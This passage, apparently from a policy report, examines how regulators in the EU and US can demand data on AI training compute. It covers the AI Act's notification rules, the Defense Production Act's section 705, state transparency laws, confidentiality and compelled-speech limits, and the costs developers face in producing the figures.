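| 1 July | The developer releases the model in the EU | Documentation complete | |
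| November | Further reinforcement learning adds 9 × 10^24, for a total of 4.2 × 10^25 | Update the documentation | |
| 1 July 2037 | Ten years after release | The duty to keep earlier versions ends | |

The date of 15 February is open to dispute. If the developer reserved the chips for this model the previous autumn, the Commission could argue that the developer already knew then that the model would cross the threshold, and that the notification was months late.

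In July, the documentation would list 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 3.0 × 10^11 parameters and about 1 × 10^6 H100-days. If each chip and its share of the data centre's equipment drew 1.4 kilowatts, the energy entry would be about 3.2 × 10^4 megawatt-hours. A national authority that asked for the compute total would receive only its order of magnitude, 10^25.

The additional training in November doesn't require a new notification, because the Commission regards the result as the same model, which has already crossed the threshold. The developer must keep assessing the model's risks. If the Commission had earlier accepted arguments that the model didn't belong in the class, and the new training substantially changed the facts behind that decision, the developer would have to notify again.

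The November training raises the model's compute by 27 per cent, but some entries in the documentation wouldn't change. The hardware entry would stay at 1 × 10^6 H100-days, because the old and new totals, about 970,000 and 1.23 million, both round to that figure. The order of magnitude of compute given to national authorities would also stay the same. The AI Office's compute entry would rise, and the energy entry for both the AI Office and national authorities would go from about 3.2 × 10^4 to 4.1 × 10^4 megawatt-hours. Officials would see the new figures only if they asked for the updated version.

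If later training takes a released model over the threshold for the first time, the two-week period starts when the developer plans that training, which could be well before the training begins.

### The US survey and the proposed quarterly notices

On 26 January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a one-time mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the large models covered by Executive Order 14110. On 11 September, it proposed regular reporting. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, would have applied to training runs of more than 10^26 operations and to very large computing clusters. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds at the time.

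Companies would have sent notices by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each notice would have identified any qualifying run or cluster planned for the next six months. Companies that had completed the January survey would have had to report only additions and changes.

The notice itself was brief. After receiving it, the bureau would have sent the company detailed questions, covering at least four topics:

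- current and planned training, including the physical and digital security of the training process
- who owns and holds the model's parameters, and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests and the measures taken in response
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

The company would have had 30 days to answer, and 14 days to send a corrected version if its notice or answers were incomplete. If the bureau needed clarification, the company would have had seven days to respond but could have asked for more time. A company that had reported once and then had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

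None of the four topics mentioned total training compute. A company would have reported that it planned a run above 10^26 operations, but the bureau would have had to ask for the exact figure. It could have done so because the list of topics wasn't exhaustive.

The proposal also left unclear how to add up compute from different stages. It defined a training run as "any process" by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. Suppose a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. If these counted as separate processes, neither would have exceeded the threshold, although together they used 1.2 × 10^26. The EU avoids this problem by counting cumulative compute.

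Fixed reporting dates would have given officials more warning of some runs and less of others. For a run planned long in advance, the bureau could have received notice almost six months before the start, much earlier than the EU would normally expect. But suppose a company decided on 16 April to start a run of 10^26 operations on 1 May. On 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take about 29 days, ending around 30 May. The company wouldn't have had to report it until 15 July, and its detailed answers might not have arrived until mid-August or later. The EU's rule would have required notification by 30 April.

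The bureau invited comments until 11 October 2024. It asked in particular whether notices should be quarterly, how it should collect and store such sensitive information, and whether the thresholds were suitable. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

### Published reports in California and New York

The state laws that followed mainly require developers to publish information. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, giving its release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

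Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries give officials some information about models that the public can't yet use, but developers don't have to announce a training run in advance or state its size.

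New York's amended RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. They will not have to disclose training compute in these reports or in the safety framework that large developers must publish.

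## The legal power to demand the data, and its limits

An official who wants a developer's training records needs either the developer's agreement or a law that compels disclosure. The US federal government relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on military supply that Congress must periodically renew. The EU's AI Act includes powers to demand information, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026.

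### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the President direct private industry for national defence, for example by making a factory fill government orders first. Section 705 lets the President collect the information needed to do this. According to the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, the President can obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require companies to keep records and file reports, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

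A 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security uses it for mandatory surveys of particular industries. The department had already used the Act in 2011 to question telecommunications companies about foreign-made equipment in their networks, Bloomberg reported at the time. The bureau's January 2024 survey of AI developers therefore followed an established practice, though it covered a new kind of product.

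The maximum fine for refusing to answer is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That is negligible for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a single training run. The Act also allows up to a year in prison for wilful refusal, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. A company that defied the court's order would be in contempt, which is much more serious than the fine.

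### Whether the Act covers civilian AI developers

The Commerce Department argued that the Act lets it demand the data. It started from the Act's broad definition of national defence, which covers military and energy production, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity". The department pointed out that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and it expected defence suppliers to need the most capable models to stay competitive.

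It then gave a reason for each kind of data it wanted. Knowing how many companies were developing such models, or had the hardware to do so, would let officials judge whether the government needed to stimulate development. Safety tests would help them decide which models defence suppliers could rely on, and details of cybersecurity would help them identify which models an enemy might disable or manipulate. Test results on dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, would let the government prepare for adversaries who used the same models.

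The Act's definition of the industrial base also supports the department, because it covers companies that could reasonably be expected to meet defence needs as well as those that already do. The connection between AI companies and defence has also become closer since 2024. In *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, The Vanguard USA reports that the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies in 2025, and agreements with eight companies in May 2026.

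The contrary argument is that Congress wrote section 705 to help the President administer a law about production and supply. Executive Order 14110 mainly concerned AI safety, and it required test results and security practices for models that developers sell mostly to civilians. If possible military usefulness were enough, section 705 would reach almost every large industry, since the armed forces also buy food, office software and insurance. On this view, the department was using a supply statute to create a safety regulator that Congress never approved. Quarterly reports with no end date also look more like supervision than an industry study.

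A court would first have to decide what the statute covers. Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. However, section 705 gives the President discretion to decide what information is "necessary or appropriate", and courts generally respect discretion that Congress has plainly granted.

The court would also have to decide whether the major questions doctrine applies. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. A developer would argue that federal oversight of frontier AI is such a matter. The government would reply that a duty to file reports doesn't restrict what anyone may build.

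Finally, the court would assess the individual questions under the lenient test in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), under which a demand is valid if the agency has authority to make it, the wording isn't too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A developer that lost its argument about the statute's scope would therefore have little chance of resisting a precise question about FLOP.

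The department probably had a stronger legal basis for demanding the compute figure than for most of the other data it wanted. The number of chips a company owns and the size of the runs it plans are measures of productive capacity, which industrial surveys have always covered. The results of a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons are much further from what those surveys collect. No court ruled on the department's authority to demand any of this data before the executive order was revoked.

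### A power that Congress has to keep renewing

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress extends it. Congress has reauthorised its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service, and has let them lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. The most recent lapse ran from October to November 2025.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions of the Act that never expire, but section 705, which officials would use to demand data, isn't one of them. Congress ended the 2025 lapse by extending the Act to 30 January 2026. The 2026 version of the briefing records a second extension, to 30 September 2026.

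A third extension followed in a temporary spending law, which moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The Act therefore didn't lapse again that autumn, but the extension added only ten weeks.

A lapse in the Act might not end the power to demand information. Section 705 gives the President this power while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards, but the expiry clause terminates section 705 along with most of the other sections. A company that received a questionnaire during a lapse could argue that the power had expired, and the government could respond that it lasted for two years after the Act lapsed.

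A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information to $100,000 and bar the President from using the information-gathering power to obtain sensitive personal information. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, with AI first on the list of fields to consider. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no version of it by August. If the bill passed, a developer would find it harder to argue that Congress regards AI as outside the Act. The bill doesn't mention training runs, so it wouldn't settle the dispute about reporting them.

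### How one signature ended the reporting duty

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded dozens of his predecessor's orders. Many accounts instead credit Executive Order 14179, an order on AI that he signed three days later, but its text describes Executive Order 14110 as already revoked. Executive Order 14179 directed agencies to review what they had done under 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

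The revocation removed the instruction to collect data about AI models but left section 705 and the 2012 delegation in place. A president could therefore restart the surveys with a new order, and a successor could stop them just as quickly. Officials who rely on this authority can't count on continuous data from one administration to the next.

The Trump administration has moved back towards reporting. In October 2026 its Super Intelligence Force, a White House working group, told the news site Axios that companies have a national security duty to report and fix AI incidents, and that this isn't voluntary. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* relays the statement and notes that it came with no monitoring mechanism or penalty. A statement to the press can't create a legal duty. The government would need a statute to punish a company that ignored it, and could try to use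 section 705.

### The Paperwork Reduction Act

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, even a federal agency with clear authority to collect data needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's staff, to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions within a year. The office assigns each approved collection a control number, which the agency must display on the form.

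The government can't penalise anyone for failing to answer a request that lacks a valid number. If the bureau sent 12 developers an unnumbered questionnaire about training compute, all 12 could ignore it, and each could raise the missing number as a complete defence at any stage, including in court. The defence doesn't cover duties that a statute itself imposes, but it would apply here because section 705 only allows the President to ask, and the duty to answer comes from the agency's request.

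The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds, and it could have questioned nine of them without approval because the approval requirement starts at ten. But the government's rules treat a requirement in a generally applicable regulation as if it affected ten or more people, however few it actually reaches. The quarterly notices proposed in 2024 would therefore have needed a control number even if only three companies had to file them.

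An approval lasts at most three years, and the agency needs new approval for any substantial change to its questions. These rules suit a stable subject such as steel production better than AI training, where methods change quickly. A form drafted in 2024, for example, might have asked mainly about pre-training, and the bureau would have needed the budget office's approval again to add detailed questions about reinforcement learning.

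### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Section 705(d) bars officials from disclosing information companies hand over if the President considers it confidential or the company has requested confidential treatment, unless the President decides that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. The 2024 proposal would have made this protection automatic for everything developers submitted. An official who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, which H.R. 7688 would also raise to $100,000.

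These rules deal with deliberate disclosure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which generally favours using compute as a policy tool, warns that such oversight also creates more opportunities for commercially sensitive information to leak. A file listing the planned runs of every leading developer would be valuable to each of those developers and to foreign intelligence services.

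A developer can't refuse a lawful demand just because the answer is a trade secret. Model size, token count and utilisation may all qualify as trade secrets, because they are valuable partly because competitors don't know them. The law mainly restricts their publication. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution. The government may have to pay compensation if it promises confidentiality, obtains the secret and then discloses it. A company that submits data knowing that the government may publish them has a much weaker claim.

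Two other federal laws support the promise of confidentiality. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential commercial information without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts that information from public requests. An official can therefore ask for more detail in a confidential report than in a published one.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If the law were amended to require developers to disclose each model's training compute, a developer could try to redact the figure as a trade secret. That would be hard to justify for a company that, like Meta, publishes its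 parameter and token counts.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, so a developer could object that a reporting law forces it to speak. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised this objection and a trade-secret claim when it sued California at the end of 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

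The strength of the objection depends on what the company must disclose. Courts are lenient towards rules that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. This approach comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisements. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to a notice about abortion services that California required some clinics to display. Courts still disagree about how far the lenient test applies outside advertising.

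A more recent case, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), is closer to AI reporting. California required large social media companies to report to the state how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on controversial subjects.

The amount of compute used to train a model, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, is a fact that a developer can calculate without taking a position on a contested issue like hate speech. A developer might dispute how the law counts synthetic data, but that is a disagreement about accounting. Assessing whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe involves much more judgement, so such an assessment is more like the reports in the X case. A court could strike down a duty to publish these assessments and leave in place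 a duty to report compute.

It also matters who receives the report. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another appeals court saw no problem with a rule requiring investment managers to disclose their holdings to a regulator in confidence. But in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors, even though the state meant to keep them private. That decision, however, rested on donors' freedom of association, and reporting the number of chips in a cluster raises no comparable concern.

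### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, and developers that dislike having several sets of rules have asked it to. But Congress has struggled to agree on terms. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

In December 2025 President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would displace conflicting state rules. An executive order can't by itself invalidate a state law, so California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act remain enforceable unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

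Congress may have changed direction with the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI. Her version would override state laws only where they were less strict than the federal law, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes.

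A federal law that displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act would take away incident reports and published safety frameworks, but no compute data. For an official who wants compute figures, the more important loss would be the states' freedom to require them later.

### Asking for data through government contracts

The federal government can also make reporting a condition of its contracts. S. 5601, which two senators introduced on 29 September 2026, would impose this condition on the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA, the bill would cover a company with at least $100 million in defence contracts for AI if that company, or the developer of the model it uses, had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years.

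These suppliers would have to report how they vet staff, control access and protect model parameters, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. The reports wouldn't include training compute, but Congress could add it. A developer that objected could decline the contract, which weakens any claim that the government had compelled it to speak. For the same reason, the requirement wouldn't cover a developer that doesn't want to sell to the armed forces or their suppliers.

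### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act gives the European Commission sole responsibility for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models. The Act explicitly covers the developers of these models, so the Commission doesn't have to argue that they belong to the defence industry. Its main powers are in four articles.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
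| 91 | Request the technical documentation and any further information | The information is necessary to assess whether the provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, with access through an online interface or other technical means, including source code | Documents have proved insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risk |
| 93 | Ask the provider to comply, to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
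| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

When the AI Office requests information under Article 91, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It may first hold a less formal discussion, which the Act calls a structured dialogue.

An official who doubts a reported total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could use Article 91 to ask for the number of active parameters, the number of training tokens and the chip logs. All three are relevant to whether the provider should have notified the Commission. An evaluation under Article 92 would help less, because experts who test the finished model or read its code can learn what it can do and how it works, but can't directly observe how many operations went into training it.

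Article 91 is also narrower than section 705 in one respect, because it covers only information necessary to assess compliance, while the American power covers studies of a whole industry. To set a better threshold, a Commission official might want to know how much compute every developer used on abandoned experiments. A binding request for that data would be hard to justify, because providers don't have to count those experiments, but the official could still ask developers to share it voluntarily.

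The EU courts might review these requests as they do the Commission's requests in competition cases. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire to a cement company because the Commission had explained its purpose too vaguely. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court held that a company must hand over documents and facts but need not give answers that amount to admitting an infringement. If the courts apply this distinction to the AI Act, a provider would have to report how many chip-hours it used, but could decline to answer a question such as why it had unlawfully failed to notify the Commission.

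### Fines, confidentiality and foreign developers

The maximum fine for failing to answer a request is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

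Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deleting the data could make it harder to compare training runs over many years, unless the Commission obtained the data partly for that purpose.

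The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU to keep the technical documentation and answer the AI Office. Free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they have systemic risk. A developer with European customers or subsidiaries risks losing revenue and assets if it ignores a fine. A developer with neither could refuse to pay, and the Commission's practical remedy would be to keep its model off the market.

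A foreign developer that never offers its model in the EU has no obligations to the Commission, even if it trains with 10^27 FLOP. The Act also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so a provider might challenge a request made during training. The Commission has a good counterargument, because the duty to notify under Article 52 can arise before training ends, but no court has yet reconciled the two provisions.

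Models that companies use only internally are a harder case. *Beyond Training* cites research by Matteo Pistillo concluding that the Act applies to internally deployed AI systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how the duties would operate in practice. A developer that used an unreleased model to write its software could still argue that it had placed nothing on the market.

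Euractiv, a news site on EU politics, reported the Commission's first binding requests for information in August 2026. A company that receives one can no longer treat answering as voluntary. The Commission's position is strongest for models released since August 2025, because providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

### What compute providers may disclose

A compute provider is in a different position from a developer because its billing records are about its customers' business. Cloud contracts usually oblige the provider to keep customer information confidential unless the law requires disclosure. The provider can therefore comply with a binding order, but it would risk breaching its contract if it answered an official's non-binding request.

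American privacy law adds a stricter limit. The Stored Communications Act bars companies that offer computing services to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, with a few exceptions such as customer consent. Officials can subpoena basic details, including the customer's name, means of payment, length of service and types of service used. They generally need a court order for more detailed records, which requires specific facts connected to a criminal investigation. It is debatable whether a log of chip-hours counts as a basic detail. Section 705 allows the President to question "any person", which includes a compute provider, but a court would have to decide how that power fits with the Stored Communications Act.

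The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about individuals, so it covers the names of the engineers who logged in but mostly not the total number of chips that a company rented. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the rules on transferring personal data between the EU and the United States add complications, which would arise if an American regulator wanted records from a European data centre. *Beyond Training* considers privacy a much bigger problem when monitoring how people use a model than when monitoring training runs, because monitoring use involves individual queries.

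The AI Act doesn't let the Commission directly question a company that only rents hardware to the developer, because Article 91 covers only the provider of the model. The Commission could instead ask the developer for its cloud invoices, or for permission to confirm them with the compute provider. The developer's consent would also satisfy the American privacy statute and most contracts, so a regulator could simplify the process by asking every developer for a signed authorisation along with its compute figure.

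*Beyond Training* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the US government require compute providers to verify who their customers are, as banks do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) develops the idea and treats compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and developers. It also acknowledges that such duties could keep smaller companies out of the market and strengthen the largest cloud companies, unless regulators make the rules and technical tools easy to use.

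The Commerce Department came close to adopting part of this plan. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any that trained a large model capable of assisting malicious cyber activity. The department relied on the President's emergency powers over foreign transactions, so the rule couldn't have covered American customers.

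The department hadn't issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on AI training. The identity checks on foreign customers also rested on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021. He didn't revoke that one, so the legal basis for the checks outlasted the basis for the training reports.

More recent action has come through export controls, which rest on a permanent statute. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the rule was the government's first policy response to a scandal over the links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence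 asset. Nvidia has also announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Such measures give officials a reason to ask who is using a cluster and where it is, but officials would still need a reporting duty aimed at training to learn how many operations a customer used to train a model.

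## What the data cost to collect, and which data are out of reach

Officials can obtain only data that someone has or can produce, and some data cost far more to produce than others. A developer already calculates some figures for its own budget. Others would require several teams to keep new records, and some belong to another company. Measuring how much capability a given amount of compute produces would require training large models purely as experiments.

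| Cost | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Compute total for a planned pre-training run | The developer needs it to budget for chips |
| Costly | Complete record of post-training on shared chips | Logs cover whole chips, not the separate jobs running on them |
| Beyond the developer's reach | Compute that another company's closed model used to write training data | The developer doesn't know that model's size |
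| Prohibitive | Experiments on how much capability compute buys | Each one needs a new large training run |

### The total for a planned run

A pre-training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 21 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. Renting the chips costs $32 million to $63 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, so a developer that underestimates the compute by a tenth will be $3 million to $6 million short. The developer therefore has to make a careful estimate before the run whether or not a regulator asks for one, and reporting it adds only the time needed to write down the figure and explain the method.

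Microsoft, at least, agrees that total compute is easy to supply. Its *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (2025) calls compute a "readily trackable metric", because providers already have to track it for other duties under the Act, such as calculating energy consumption. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the German economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. Most of the paper argues for lighter duties, so this concession is fairly strong evidence.

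However, companies may not keep an exact compute figure for each model. Erben and colleagues expect major developers to account carefully for their spending on compute, but suspect that developers document their estimates of the number of operations less formally than a regulator would need. Erben and colleagues base much of their guidance on informal conversations with employees of AI companies, and Microsoft gives no data on its own practice, so neither source's claims rest on a survey.

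A finance department can know exactly what the company spent on chips even if nobody has calculated how many operations went into one model under the EU's counting rules. The bill covers abandoned trial runs, which the rules exclude, and may omit the compute another department used to generate synthetic data. The planned total for pre-training is easy to calculate because it avoids these complications. The final cumulative total has to account for them, although the European Commission's 30 per cent margin means that a developer needn't resolve all of them exactly.

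### Post-training on shared chips

Post-training is harder to document because the work is often split among teams. One team may fine-tune a model on example answers while another runs reinforcement learning for mathematics and a third trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. To calculate the compute for each stage, the developer needs to know how many tokens the model trained on, how many it generated during the stage and which parameters the team froze. Erben and colleagues would also like developers to supply a formula for every phase, diagrams of how data move between phases, and statistics on the length of the training texts. Every team has to record this information in the same way, preferably as it works.

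Chip logs capture every operation whatever the training technique, but when several programs share a chip, current tools can't measure each program's utilisation separately. If 1,000 H100s each run both reinforcement learning and a service that answers customers' questions for 30 days, at 40 per cent utilisation, they perform about 1.0 × 10^24 operations. It's impossible to tell from the logs whether training took a tenth of these or nine-tenths. If the programs used different number formats, even the total is uncertain.

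A developer could use separate chips for the training whose compute it has to count. Erben and colleagues warn that this may slow the work, because the programs then have to exchange data between machines. Separation can also leave chips idle. If it left 1,000 chips unused for an extra tenth of the year, the wasted rent would be $1.3 million to $2.6 million. Having each program count its own tokens is cheaper and lets the developer apply the parameter-based formula to each job, but it works only if every team's software keeps the count.

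Exclusions can add to this cost. The Commission lets providers leave out evaluations and the training of some helper models, but a provider that does so has to separate that work from the rest. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advise regulators against excluding particular techniques. The cost of detailed tracking falls most heavily on developers near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP with everything included can skip the separation, because it is below the threshold either way. One at 1.1 × 10^25 has good reason to do it, since the exclusions might take it below the threshold.

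The volume of logs is another problem. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues. A run of 10^26 FLOP on such a cluster would take about 29 days and have around 1,400 failures. Recording one reading per chip per minute would produce more than 4 billion readings. Erben and colleagues suggest that, instead of full logs, regulators accept the average share of chips taking part, their average utilisation and the total running time. These figures are enough to repeat the hardware-based calculation, but an official who sees only averages can't tell when the cluster switched from one job to another.

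Developers may also have to repeat the work for each version of a model. Microsoft asked the Commission to require updated documentation only for substantially changed models, arguing that an update for every minor fine-tune could discourage safety improvements. The compute entry adds little to this burden. A small change such as the preference tuning of Tülu 405B uses far too little compute to alter a total rounded to two significant figures, and a developer that keeps a running count could confirm this in minutes. Descriptions of the data or training methods might still need rewriting.

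### The American estimate of 5,000 hours

When the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its quarterly reports in September 2024, it estimated in the Federal Register that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on them. The bureau thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. If all 15 had to report, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, or 83 a quarter. If only five did, the average would be 1,000 hours a year, or 250 a quarter.

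A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so these averages equal one-sixth to one-half of a full-time job. At an assumed $200 an hour, 1,000 hours cost $200,000. Renting the chips for a single run at the proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cost $105 million to $211 million, so the reports would add at most about 0.2 per cent to that cost.

The bureau didn't publish a breakdown of the 5,000 hours or say how many respondents it had assumed. It could draw on its January 2024 survey, but it set no limit on how many questions it could ask after each notice. Answering those questions, with any corrections and clarifications, could take much longer than writing the notice.

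The bureau planned to use an existing approval for its industrial surveys and believed the extra hours wouldn't change that approval's overall cost estimate. Most questions in those surveys are about topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and production, and a company's administrative staff can often answer them. The AI reports would also have covered tests for dangerous capabilities and the protection of model parameters. Engineers and security staff would have had to supply that information, and lawyers would probably have checked every answer.

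It is also unclear whether the estimate included the initial cost of new record-keeping systems. The Paperwork Reduction Act defines burden broadly enough to include them, but the bureau gave no separate figure for them. At $200 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost the whole industry $1 million a year, less than one company would waste in rent by leaving 1,000 chips idle for a tenth of the year. The estimate is plausible if companies could report from existing records, but probably far too low if they had to reorganise their clusters to produce new records.

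### Data that other companies hold

A developer that uses another company's closed model through an online interface can't look up how much compute it took to generate the output. In Erben and colleagues' account of Tülu 405B's preference tuning, for example, an outside model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers. The developer knows from its invoices how many tokens it bought, but to convert tokens into operations it also needs the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which companies with closed models usually keep secret.

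Suppose a developer buys a trillion tokens of private synthetic text written by a closed model. The Commission wants the developer to count the compute used to write that text. This would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP if the model uses 20 billion parameters for each token, and 8 × 10^23 if it uses 400 billion. The developer can report and explain this range, but it can't tell from its own records which end is closer to the true figure.

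The AI Office may be better placed than a closed model's customer to find out how much compute the model needs for a task. The Model Documentation Form has a field for the compute a model needs for a sample task after training, and providers disclose that figure only to authorities. An official who can show that a request for the documentation is necessary could therefore use it to check the customer's estimate. The Act's confidentiality rules would make it difficult to give the customer the figure.

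A developer that plans early enough can solve some of these problems cheaply through its contracts. A company that rents chips can require the compute provider to supply chip-hours and electricity readings. A buyer of synthetic data can ask how many tokens the seller generated, including rejected ones, and how large a model it used. Microsoft points out that a company modifying someone else's model may have no basis for knowing how much compute was used to train the original. The company can ask for the figure before it signs a licence, but a small company has little power to insist and may have to rely on the Commission's fallback.

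Microsoft went further and asked the Commission to stop requiring providers to track the compute used to generate synthetic data. It argued that an entire synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training data, and that isolating the compute for the part that does is "technically infeasible". The Commission's final rule avoids some of this difficulty by also counting the compute for rejected samples. A developer that recorded which model generated a dataset, and how many tokens it generated, can calculate the compute with one multiplication.

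The objection is stronger for old datasets that several teams have filtered, mixed and copied without keeping such records. The small *It's All Training* team kept records that let it separate the chip-hours behind its final dataset from those spent on exploratory work. A company with hundreds of engineers and years of accumulated data may be unable to do this for its old data, but it can start labelling new data as it generates them.

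Developers may be unable to find out how much compute went into generating the synthetic text they find online, because it is hard to recognise such text and harder to identify the model that wrote it. The Commission excludes this compute, so developers don't need the figure to report their totals, but an official who wanted to know how much the exclusion leaves out could only guess. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and machines wrote a tenth of the text. Generating that tenth would have taken 3 × 10^23 FLOP with a model of 100 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10^24 with one of 405 billion. The excluded compute would then equal between 3 and 13 per cent of the training compute, or more if the people who published the text had discarded other samples first.

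### How much capability came from a helper model

Even if companies cooperated fully with one another, officials couldn't tell how much of a model's capability came from the auxiliary models used in its training. Erben and colleagues consider a case where every developer discloses the training compute of every model involved. An official could add up the operations, but not tell how much they had improved the main model's training data.

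Preference tuning raised Tülu 405B's average test score by three points. To find out how much the rating model contributed, the developer could repeat the tuning with a weaker one. If the score then rose by only one point, the other two points would depend on the better ratings, but also on the answers being rated and on what the main model had already learned.

Erben and colleagues add that even a reliable measurement of the gain in test points wouldn't give a figure in FLOP. One could count the operations that produced the ratings, or estimate how much extra pre-training would have raised the score by the same two points. These methods measure different things and could give wildly different results. More record-keeping by the developer wouldn't settle which one a law should use.

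### Experiments at full scale

A developer's records show how much compute it used and how well the resulting model performs, but not how well the model would have performed with less compute or an older training method. Researchers measure this directly with ablation studies, in which they retrain a model with one part of the method removed or changed and compare the results. Erben and colleagues call such evidence "prohibitively expensive" to gather for the largest models and ask whether enforcement authorities could dedicate resources to a few targeted studies.

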